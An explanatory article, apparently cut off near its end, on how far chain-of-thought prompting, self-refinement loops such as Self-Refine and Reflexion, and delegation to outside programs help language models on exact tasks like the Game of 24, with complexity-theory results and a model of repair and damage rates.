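# Limits of Prompting and Self-Reflection for Language Models on Exact Algorithmic Problems

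## Exact problems, chain of thought and reflection loops

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Users can often get better answers from a model without retraining it, by asking it to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or to criticise its answer and try again. Both techniques help on many tasks, but results are more mixed on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, such as multiplying long numbers, planning a sequence of moves, or colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour. On these problems, a round of self-criticism can lower accuracy. Researchers study when more written reasoning or self-critique helps, and what an ordinary program adds when it takes over part of the work.

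### An exact task: the Game of 24

An exact task is one where a program can check the answer and a nearly right answer counts as wrong. In the Game of 24, for example, the player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the game as a test for language models, with 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. Here are three possible answers to that puzzle.

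| Answer | Numbers it uses | Value | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 24 | right |
| 13 + 9 + 10 ÷ 4 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 24.5 | wrong value |
| 4 × (10 − 4) | 4, 4, 10 | 24 | wrong numbers |

The checking program compares the numbers in the expression with those in the puzzle and calculates the expression's value. The numbers must match and the value must equal the target; an answer that is off by half a point earns nothing. The program does not need a stored solution. For the puzzle 4, 4, 6, 12, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) gives both (12 − 4 − 4) × 6 and 4 × (12 ÷ (6 − 4)), and the program accepts either. It is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, and it also accepts every right one.

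An answer can be checked in a few operations, but finding one requires search. A player combines two of the four numbers, then two of the remaining three, then the last two, which gives at most 3,888 ways through the puzzle. A program can try them all almost instantly. The verifier in *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) checks each step of a written solution as well as the final line.

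### Writing one token at a time

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early choice can determine the outcome. Suppose the model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, and begins with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24. The model can then recover only by writing that the start was wrong and beginning again. When Yao and colleagues sampled step-by-step answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, about 60% had failed after the first step.

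A language model retains nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a prompt to an answer, so a second call can take the first into account only if the second prompt includes the first answer. Chat programs insert that answer invisibly. All the self-criticism procedures below do the same, and their "memory" is text that a program pastes back into the prompt.

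### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only final answers, but when they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. For the largest models, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of similar school problems, more than doubled. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with answer-only examples.

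In the models Wei and colleagues tested, reasoning steps helped because they had content and the answer could draw on them. To test whether longer text helps just by giving the model more computation before it answers, they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, both in this test and when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer.

The same paper has a less encouraging result for exact tasks. Of 50 wrong answers by one model, 46% came from chains of thought that were almost correct, with an arithmetic slip, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. An exact check gives no partial credit for such answers.

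Chain of thought did not help at first on the Game of 24. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. It solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote out three intermediate equations. Writing the equations gives the model room to do the arithmetic but doesn't help it choose the first pair of numbers.

Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. These are called reasoning models. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that in the common method, the model attempts mathematics and coding problems, a program checks each result, and only correct attempts earn a reward. The checker has therefore shaped the model even if no checker is present when the model later answers a user.

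These models do much better on the game, though how much better depends on the puzzles. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reports 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek R1. o3 scored 85% on the easier set but 22% on the harder one, where all three models sometimes produced endless chains of reasoning in which arithmetic errors seemed to multiply. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2% for an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it used a different prompting method and a public collection of puzzles, so the results are not directly comparable.

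Difficulty matters for newer models too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested recent models on probability questions. They averaged 96% on standard questions and 59% on questions built to provoke a wrong intuition. Chain of thought made only a modest difference on the standard questions but a much larger one on the others.

### Self-Refine: the model as its own critic

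A reflection loop is a procedure in which a model answers, receives or writes a critique, and answers again. If no information from outside reaches the model about whether its answer is right, the revision is intrinsic self-correction. The best-known version comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It uses one model and three prompts:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a first answer.
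2. The same model receives the problem and its answer, with a prompt that asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that points to a particular passage and proposes a concrete change.
3. A control program looks for a stop signal in the feedback, such as a score. If it finds one, or if the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), it returns the latest answer.
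4. Otherwise the model receives the problem again, together with all the earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new answer. The loop returns to step 2.

In one example, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version uses.

Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as dialogue replies, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On school mathematics, the only task with a single right answer per question, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%.

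The mathematics result arose because ChatGPT's feedback was that "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left nothing to revise. A manual review of 35 failed revisions of mathematics and code traced most failures to the feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied a good suggestion in only 6%.

A round of revision has a repair rate, the share of wrong answers it makes right, and a damage rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong. Madaan and colleagues also ran a variant that could do no damage, because it let the model revise only when its answer was wrong. Accuracy then rose by 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. Feedback like this, which draws on the known correct answer, is called oracle feedback. Exact tasks differ in how far such results carry over to practice, because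 a user can check the answer to a new Game of 24 puzzle from the rules alone but has no answer key for a new word problem.

A loop also uses several model calls on one problem, so a fair comparison gives resampling the same number of calls. Resampling means asking the same question again without any critique or record of earlier attempts. Madaan and colleagues compared refined outputs with four fresh samples, and human judges preferred the refined ones, but their preference is little evidence about arithmetic. The wording of the feedback prompt also matters, because task-specific hints can inflate the results. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which runs Self-Refine for up to ten rounds, keeps its feedback prompts generic for this reason.

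### Reflexion: a separate evaluator and a memory

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a prompted model called the actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model call receives the record of the attempt, the score and the notes from earlier failures, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do next time. The control program stores the note, keeping between one and three in total, and starts a new attempt with the stored notes in the actor's prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the program reaches its trial limit.

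One task in AlfWorld, a text simulation of a household, was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The actor found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use a lamp there. The note after this failure recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, the actor went straight there and succeeded.

Reflexion therefore differs from Self-Refine mainly in what evaluates the output, and Shinn and colleagues used several very different evaluators under the same name.

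| Task | Evaluator | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA) | Exact comparison with the reference answer | The answer key |
| Household errands (AlfWorld) | A hand-written rule, or another model call | The record of the attempt |
| Writing Python or Rust functions | Up to six unit tests | Tests that the model wrote and a computer ran |

The AlfWorld rule triggered reflection when the actor had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The answer key provides oracle feedback, the rule provides a crude but independent signal, and the model call may miss the same errors as the actor. A reflection loop's performance on exact tasks depends heavily on which of these provides the feedback.

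Reflexion's results made the idea popular. With it, GPT-4 solved 91.0% of HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, compared with 80.1% without it. In AlfWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, while the same agent retrying without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. Accuracy on 100 HotPotQA questions rose by about 20 points. Plain retries had solved none of the questions the agent initially failed, so the gain did not come from retrying alone. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the runs ended after four trials because the agent was not improving.

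On a second set of Python problems, MBPP, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt, at 77.1% against 80.1%, because the model's own tests passed too many wrong programs. Of the MBPP programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval, and in those cases the loop stopped and submitted the faulty program. Many of the programs that failed the tests were in fact correct, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. These percentages are shares of the programs that passed or failed the tests. They therefore differ from the usual error rates of a checker, which are the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects.

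Shinn and colleagues also tested the method's components separately on 50 hard Rust problems. A single attempt solved 60%. Tests without written reflection also gave 60%, reflection without tests gave 52%, and the two together gave 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the results are only suggestive. A plausible cause of the drop to 52% is that, without tests, the loop had no way to stop at a correct program, so the model kept editing it.

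Later work has largely reproduced the gains. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval and from 32% to 44% on HotPotQA, where the original work had reported a rise from 34% to 51%. They also found notes that repeated the earlier mistake and off-by-one errors that recurred across attempts. The design is still in use, and a home-automation agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) runs the Reflexion loop with a memory of at most three notes.

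### Four jobs for an outside program

These systems all surround the model with ordinary software, whose contribution is easy to overlook. The software can do four separate things.

A search tool that fetches a Wikipedia article adds facts to the prompt that the model might otherwise lack or misremember. This matters for HotPotQA but hardly at all for the Game of 24, where the puzzle already contains all the information the player needs.

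External execution means running a program in an ordinary interpreter outside the model. In code simulation, the model instead works out in text what the program would output. *PEA* (2025) splits the Game of 24 into generating every valid expression and testing whether each equals 24, and leaves both steps to code. This approach solved all 100 of the hardest puzzles from the *Tree of Thoughts* collection with every model tested. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 60 of them with chain of thought.

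The Game of 24 checker tests whether an expression the model has proposed is correct, but the model still has to find a better one itself.

An outside program can also control the loop, by deciding which prompt comes next, what to store and when to stop. Van Duijn and colleagues call this kind of program a harness. Self-Refine has one, although in its basic form nothing outside the model computes or checks anything. Tree of Thoughts shows how much control alone can improve results. GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and labelled each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", while a program kept the five most promising positions at every step. The model did all the arithmetic and judging, and Yao and colleagues reported a success rate of 74%, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought. The search used many more model calls than a single chain, but the extra calls do not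 explain the whole gain, because the best of 100 independent chains did clearly worse.

Most practical systems combine several of these jobs. When Reflexion writes code, a computer runs the program, tests check its output, and the harness determines whether to try again, all before the model reflects. The whole system produced the rise from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, and attributing that rise to self-reflection alone would require experiments that change one part at a time.

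## Theory: what written steps can compute and how errors add up

Complexity theory can show which problems a model could solve with a given number of written steps, and elementary probability gives the chance that a long series of steps has no mistakes. Together they explain how a model can need a chain of thought for an exact task and still fail at it.

### Why an immediate answer allows little serial work

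Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position draws on information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, and all positions do this at the same time. A longer input adds parallel work, but the number of operations that must happen one after another stays the same because the number of layers sets it.

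Suppose five balls lie under five cups, and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. A person would update the arrangement after each swap. A model with 100 layers cannot make 1,000 updates in a row, so it would have to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, but the number of rounds grows with the list and eventually exceeds the number of layers.

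In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a precise limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to store a token's position, then a circuit of constant depth can do the same computation. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The circuit may be wider for longer inputs, within limits, but its depth stays the same.

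Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The class includes substantial problems such as multiplying integers and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. Tracking the cups through a list of any length probably lies outside it, and so does deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. Both exclusions rest on unproven conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), points out that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

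### What written steps add

After a model writes a token, all its layers run again with that token in the input. A 1,000-token chain of thought therefore allows 1,000 passes in sequence, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. In the cup game, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power written steps add to a transformer when the number of steps grows at different rates with the input length *n*.

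| Steps | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What some transformer can do | Upper limit for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Some problems in TC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | No concrete gain identified | L |
| Linear | 1,000 | Simulate any finite automaton | Context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Solve any problem in P | P |

L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*, which is enough for a few pointers into the input but not for a copy of it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter limit for standard softmax attention, under which logarithmically many steps stay within TC⁰.

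A finite automaton reads its input once, symbol by symbol, and moves between a fixed set of states. The cup game is an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the balls. Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class. A machine can recognise them with memory proportional to the input length, provided it guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. P contains the problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

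The results for linear and polynomial chains follow from a general relation between *t*(*n*) written steps and the running time of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

On the left, a transformer needs about one token for each step of the machine. On the right, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in time roughly quadratic in the number of tokens (the tilde omits logarithmic factors), because each new token may attend to all earlier ones.

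The proof of the left half constructs a transformer in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Because the transformer never writes out the tape, it finds the current position by adding up all the moves so far, then reads the symbol from the latest token that records a write at that position.

Additional steps also keep adding power beyond the rates in the table. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that, for any reasonable chain length *r*(*n*) of at least *n* and any ε > 0, increasing the length to *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable. For example, a chain of length *n*^1.01 can decide problems that no chain of length proportional to *n* can. The result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, since it builds on a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems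 when they have more time.

Graph colouring is NP-complete, so if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every instance. Neither can an ordinary program with polynomial running time. Delegating a colouring problem to a program may reduce the computation needed and improve accuracy, but it doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

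### How long the chain has to be

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that these models cannot solve several basic problems in a handful of tokens, so they cannot avoid the risks of long chains on those problems. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The obvious chain gives the parity after each bit, so for 1011 it reads odd, odd, even, odd. They proved that any chain that works must grow at least in proportion to the string's length.

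The proof uses hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. Amiri and colleagues fix some of the input bits to draw the heads' attention, so that every intermediate result depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer. Flipping any one of the many bits still free would change the true parity but not the answer, so the short chain must sometimes be wrong.

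The same method gives a linear lower bound for the middle digit of a product and for the median of a list. For finding a route through a network, the bound grows with the number of connections. A well-designed chain can write out the full product of two *N*-digit numbers in about *N* log *N* steps, whereas the school method takes about *N*².

Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC⁰, so the limit on immediate answers does not explain why models need steps for them. Amiri and colleagues point to sensitivity, which is how often changing one input bit changes the answer. Some transformers could in principle compute parity in one pass, but training rarely finds the weights to do so for long inputs. When the researchers trained small transformers to write 12-digit products directly, accuracy fell on the middle digits, which are the most sensitive, even when the first and last digits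 were right.

Training worked much better with written steps. On strings of up to 500 bits, models still learned parity when the chain gave only about every third intermediate result, but not when it gave far fewer. A row of dots helped far less. The theoretical explanation is that, under hard attention, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial. This fits Wei and colleagues' result with dots on school mathematics.

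These lower bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether softer forms of attention allow shorter chains that a model can also learn.

### From possible weights to trained models

The positive results above show only that some setting of the weights solves each problem. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their weights by hand, and they caution that training may not find similar ones. The limits also apply to trained models, because if no weights can solve a problem under the stated assumptions, training can't produce weights that do.

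The hand-built transformers also differ from real ones by spreading attention equally over the top-scoring tokens and using a modified normalisation step. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a similar simulation of Turing machines with standard softmax attention and the low numerical precision common in practice, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time.

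They then tested what transformers learn in practice by training small ones to imitate a search program on hard Sudokus. Six-layer models trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the numerical precision had almost no effect. Another remedy was to have the model summarise the state of the search every 512 tokens and continue from the summary alone. A 12-layer model that did this solved 99.96% of a sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each.

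### The chance of a run without errors

Suppose a solution takes *n* steps, every step has to be right, and each goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that the first step is right is 1 − ε, the probability that the first two are right is (1 − ε)², and so on:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right})=(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formal proof. Setting the probability to one half and solving for *n* gives the length at which a model has even odds:

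$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{0.693}{\varepsilon}$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Even odds at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps |

The school method for multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products. If each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right in only 1.8% of attempts. This rises to 67% with a per-product accuracy of 99.9%, and to 96% with 99.99%. Models with these three accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single-digit products. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete.

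The Sudoku results show how small ε can become. Under the formula, a 92% success rate on chains of at least a million tokens implies at most about one fatal error per 12 million tokens. That model had learned a single procedure from billions of training tokens, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a general-purpose model makes errors when asked to multiply numbers.

### When errors cluster, get repaired or go to a vote

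Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster, the same average error rate leaves more runs with no errors. Suppose a model makes an error in 0.1% of steps on half of its problems and in 1.9% on the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 steps it gets 90% of the first group right and 15% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 53%, compared with 37% if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds a similar split in long tasks, where runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and uses the formula for independent errors as a baseline.

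Errors can also cluster within a run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which also models an error rate that rises with depth, found an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 22 steps without an error, compared with 21 steps if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate. Clustering of this strength hardly changes the chance of a flawless run, but it makes recovery harder after an error.

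Repairing errors can improve the odds much more. If a model fixes 90% of its errors before they affect the answer and never changes a correct step, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 to 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error that can still be repaired, or beyond repair. Over long runs, survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects errors and recovers from them.

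The evidence on whether models actually recover from errors is mixed. The same work cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On one set of visual puzzles, however, they did so in only 23% of such cases.

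Voting attacks the error rate directly. If a program asks for each step three times and takes the majority, a wrong result needs at least two wrong votes, which has a probability of at most

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3$$

For ε = 1% this is about 0.03%. The chance of an error-free run then falls to 50% at roughly 2,300 steps, but voting takes three times the computation. The calculation assumes that the three votes fail independently. If all three make the same mistake once in 1,000 steps because they misread the problem in the same way, the 50% point drops to about 560 steps, and extra votes can't raise it past 693. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes such voting for business workflows. The method needs a task that divides into small steps whose results can be compared, and *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that long tasks require decomposition.

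### The formal case for delegation

A model could also use an interpreter for the long computation. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) try to prove that this makes more solutions possible. They offer two theorems comparing a language model that only writes text with the same model connected to an outside tool.

The first concerns solutions that a model produces with more than some minimum probability. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it should keep all the text-only solutions. To show that the tool adds solutions, Lin and Xu imagine a problem that requires the output of a random oracle, a black box that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input. Without a tool to query the oracle, the model has to guess the string, so its chance of producing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2^*m*. For 256 bits, that chance is practically zero.

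This proof is sound for a black box but has little bearing on Python. A random oracle, like a search engine, holds information that the text-only model cannot derive. A Python program is a list of instructions, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that some transformer could carry them out in writing. Lin and Xu offer the oracle as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, but a person could compute SHA-256 by hand, given enough time.

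Their second theorem does address computation. It limits both models to *B* tokens, including the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, while writing out every check takes many millions. For any budget *B*, the written simulation therefore exceeds the limit above some problem size, while the program still fits.

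The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The program's length stays constant as the problem grows. This holds for a loop up to 10 million, because the prompt can state that number in a few tokens. It fails for some of Lin and Xu's other examples, such as searching a large graph, unless the graph sits in a file that the program can read. If the prompt has to list every connection, the input alone eventually exceeds the budget.
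- The model writes a correct program, and the interpreter finishes it in reasonable time and returns a short result.
- The two models follow the same algorithm. Lin and Xu count strategies, not solved problems. A text-only model can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one within a small budget, but it can use the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

The lower bounds of Amiri and colleagues partly fill the last gap by ruling out short chains for certain problems, whatever the algorithm. But the chain these problems require is often only about as long as the input, so delegation saves at most a modest factor in tokens. The formal case for delegation is strongest where a short question requires a long computation, as in many searches. Execution also avoids the errors that build up when a model carries out each operation in text. The theorem does not account for these errors.

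Models also don't always use tools well when they have them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that Qwen3 reasoning models made almost no tool calls in 400 runs with tools available. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that on mathematical tasks, tools could shorten the reasoning without much gain in accuracy. Tools helped more in Lin and Xu's own experiment, which trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. On 15.4% of the problems, the model with Python found a solution and the text-only model never did. The reverse happened on 1.8%, although in theory a model with a tool should be able to solve everything the text-only model can.

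### What the theorems cannot show about a given model

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but the Game of 24 always has four numbers. With values from 1 to 13 there are only 1,820 different puzzles, so a network could store an answer to each and reply at once. Theorems about TC⁰ therefore don't explain why GPT-4 solved so few puzzles when it answered directly. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn in their 2022 paper that a transformer may easily solve small instances of a problem it cannot solve at scale.

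The theorems also don't explain why a model failed in a particular case. A model that gets a 20-digit product wrong may have learned no general procedure, may know the procedure but have slipped once in 400 steps, or may have stopped too early. All three explanations are compatible with every result above. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

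The error formula has a similar weakness, because it takes ε as given. Some value of ε fits any single success rate, so testing the formula requires scores at two lengths. If a model succeeds 50% of the time at 69 steps, the formula predicts 25% at 138. A higher score would suggest that the model repairs some errors or that its errors cluster, and a lower one would suggest that steps become less reliable as the problem gets longer.

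## Theory: where a repeated revision loop settles

The error formula describes a single attempt at a problem. The accuracy of a reflection loop also depends on its repair and damage rates, so the same loop can raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another.

### One round of repair and damage

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A round of revision then repairs 40% of the wrong answers and damages 10% of the right ones. It gains 16 right answers and loses 6, which leaves 70. Write *p* for the share of answers that are right before the round, *r* for the repair rate and *d* for the damage rate:

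$$p_{\text{next}}=p(1-d)+(1-p)r$$

Here *p*(1 − *d*) counts the right answers that survive, and (1 − *p*)*r* counts the wrong ones that revision repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the gains, (1 − *p*)*r*, equal the losses, *pd*. Solving for *p* gives the value at which the loop settles:

$$p^*=\frac{r}{r+d}$$

In the example this is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. The change in one round works out as (*r* + *d*)(*p*\* − *p*), so a round helps only while accuracy is below *p*\*. If the two rates stay the same from round to round, each round multiplies the distance to *p*\* by 1 − *r* − *d*. After *t* rounds from a starting accuracy *p*₀,

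$$p_t=p^*+(1-r-d)^t\,(p_0-p^*)$$

With *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, the distance halves each time:

| First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 80% |

Improvement, plateau and decline can therefore all come from the same two rates. Accuracy can plateau while individual answers keep changing. At 80%, each round still makes eight correct answers in every 100 wrong and corrects eight others. Accuracy can also plateau because both rates are close to zero, as when ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own mathematics answers in the Self-Refine experiments.

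If *d* is zero and *r* is positive, the loop eventually gets every answer right, even if *r* is small. Oracle feedback makes *d* zero when it stops the model from changing right answers. If *r* + *d* = 1, a new answer is equally likely to be right whether the old one was right or wrong. Revision then performs the same as resampling, and accuracy reaches its final value after one round.

### Why a strong first answer is harder to improve

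A round raises accuracy only if

$$r>\frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. With 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a loop that damages more than about 5% of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the same warning for models with high initial accuracy. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the inequality as a stopping rule, continuing the loop only while *r*/*d* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). To apply the rule, a developer must measure *r*, *d* and *p* on problems with known answers.

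Accuracy before and after a round is not enough to determine the repair and damage rates. Reitich reanalysed a published experiment in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction on school mathematics. The round broke between eight right answers, if it repaired none of the nine wrong ones, and 17, if it repaired them all. The damage rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but the repair rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

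### Two worked cases

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong after one round of self-correction without outside feedback. Two of its cases start from almost the same accuracy. In one, Mistral Large attempted SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

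The published changes are shares of all problems, so *r* is the share corrected divided by the share that was wrong before the revision, and *d* is the share changed from right to wrong divided by the share that was right before it.

| | Mistral Large, SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| Wrong to right, share of all problems | 32.5% | 12.75% |
| Right to wrong, share of all problems | 2.1% | 13.25% |
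| Repair rate *r* | 32.5 ÷ 65.4 ≈ 0.50 | 12.75 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.20 |
| Damage rate *d* | 2.1 ÷ 34.6 ≈ 0.06 | 13.25 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.38 |
| After one round, measured | 65.0% | 34.5% |
| After two rounds, extrapolated | 78% | 34% |
| Eventually, extrapolated | 89% | 34% |

Haiku's accuracy barely changed, although 26% of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At these rates, further rounds would change which answers are right without improving accuracy. Mistral Large's accuracy would keep rising, because revision rarely replaced a satisfying assignment with an incorrect one.

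Stav and colleagues ran only one round, so any result for later rounds is extrapolated, and the 89% figure depends heavily on a few answers. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 234 formulas, of which Mistral Large first got 81 right and then changed five of those to wrong answers. The same calculation would give 95% if it had changed two, and 80% if it had changed ten.

A more serious worry is that a repair rate of 0.50 is ambiguous. It could mean that every wrong answer has an even chance of repair in each round, or that the model always repairs half of the wrong answers and never the other half. In the second case, accuracy could not pass 67%, even without any damage. This case is realistic because the model always picked its most probable next token. If a later round used the same prompt with only the latest answer in it, an answer that came back unchanged once should come back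 unchanged every time.

### How well constant rates predict later rounds

The published theory closest to this calculation is Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They derive the same recursion and limit, calling 1 − *d* the confidence level and *r* the critique score.

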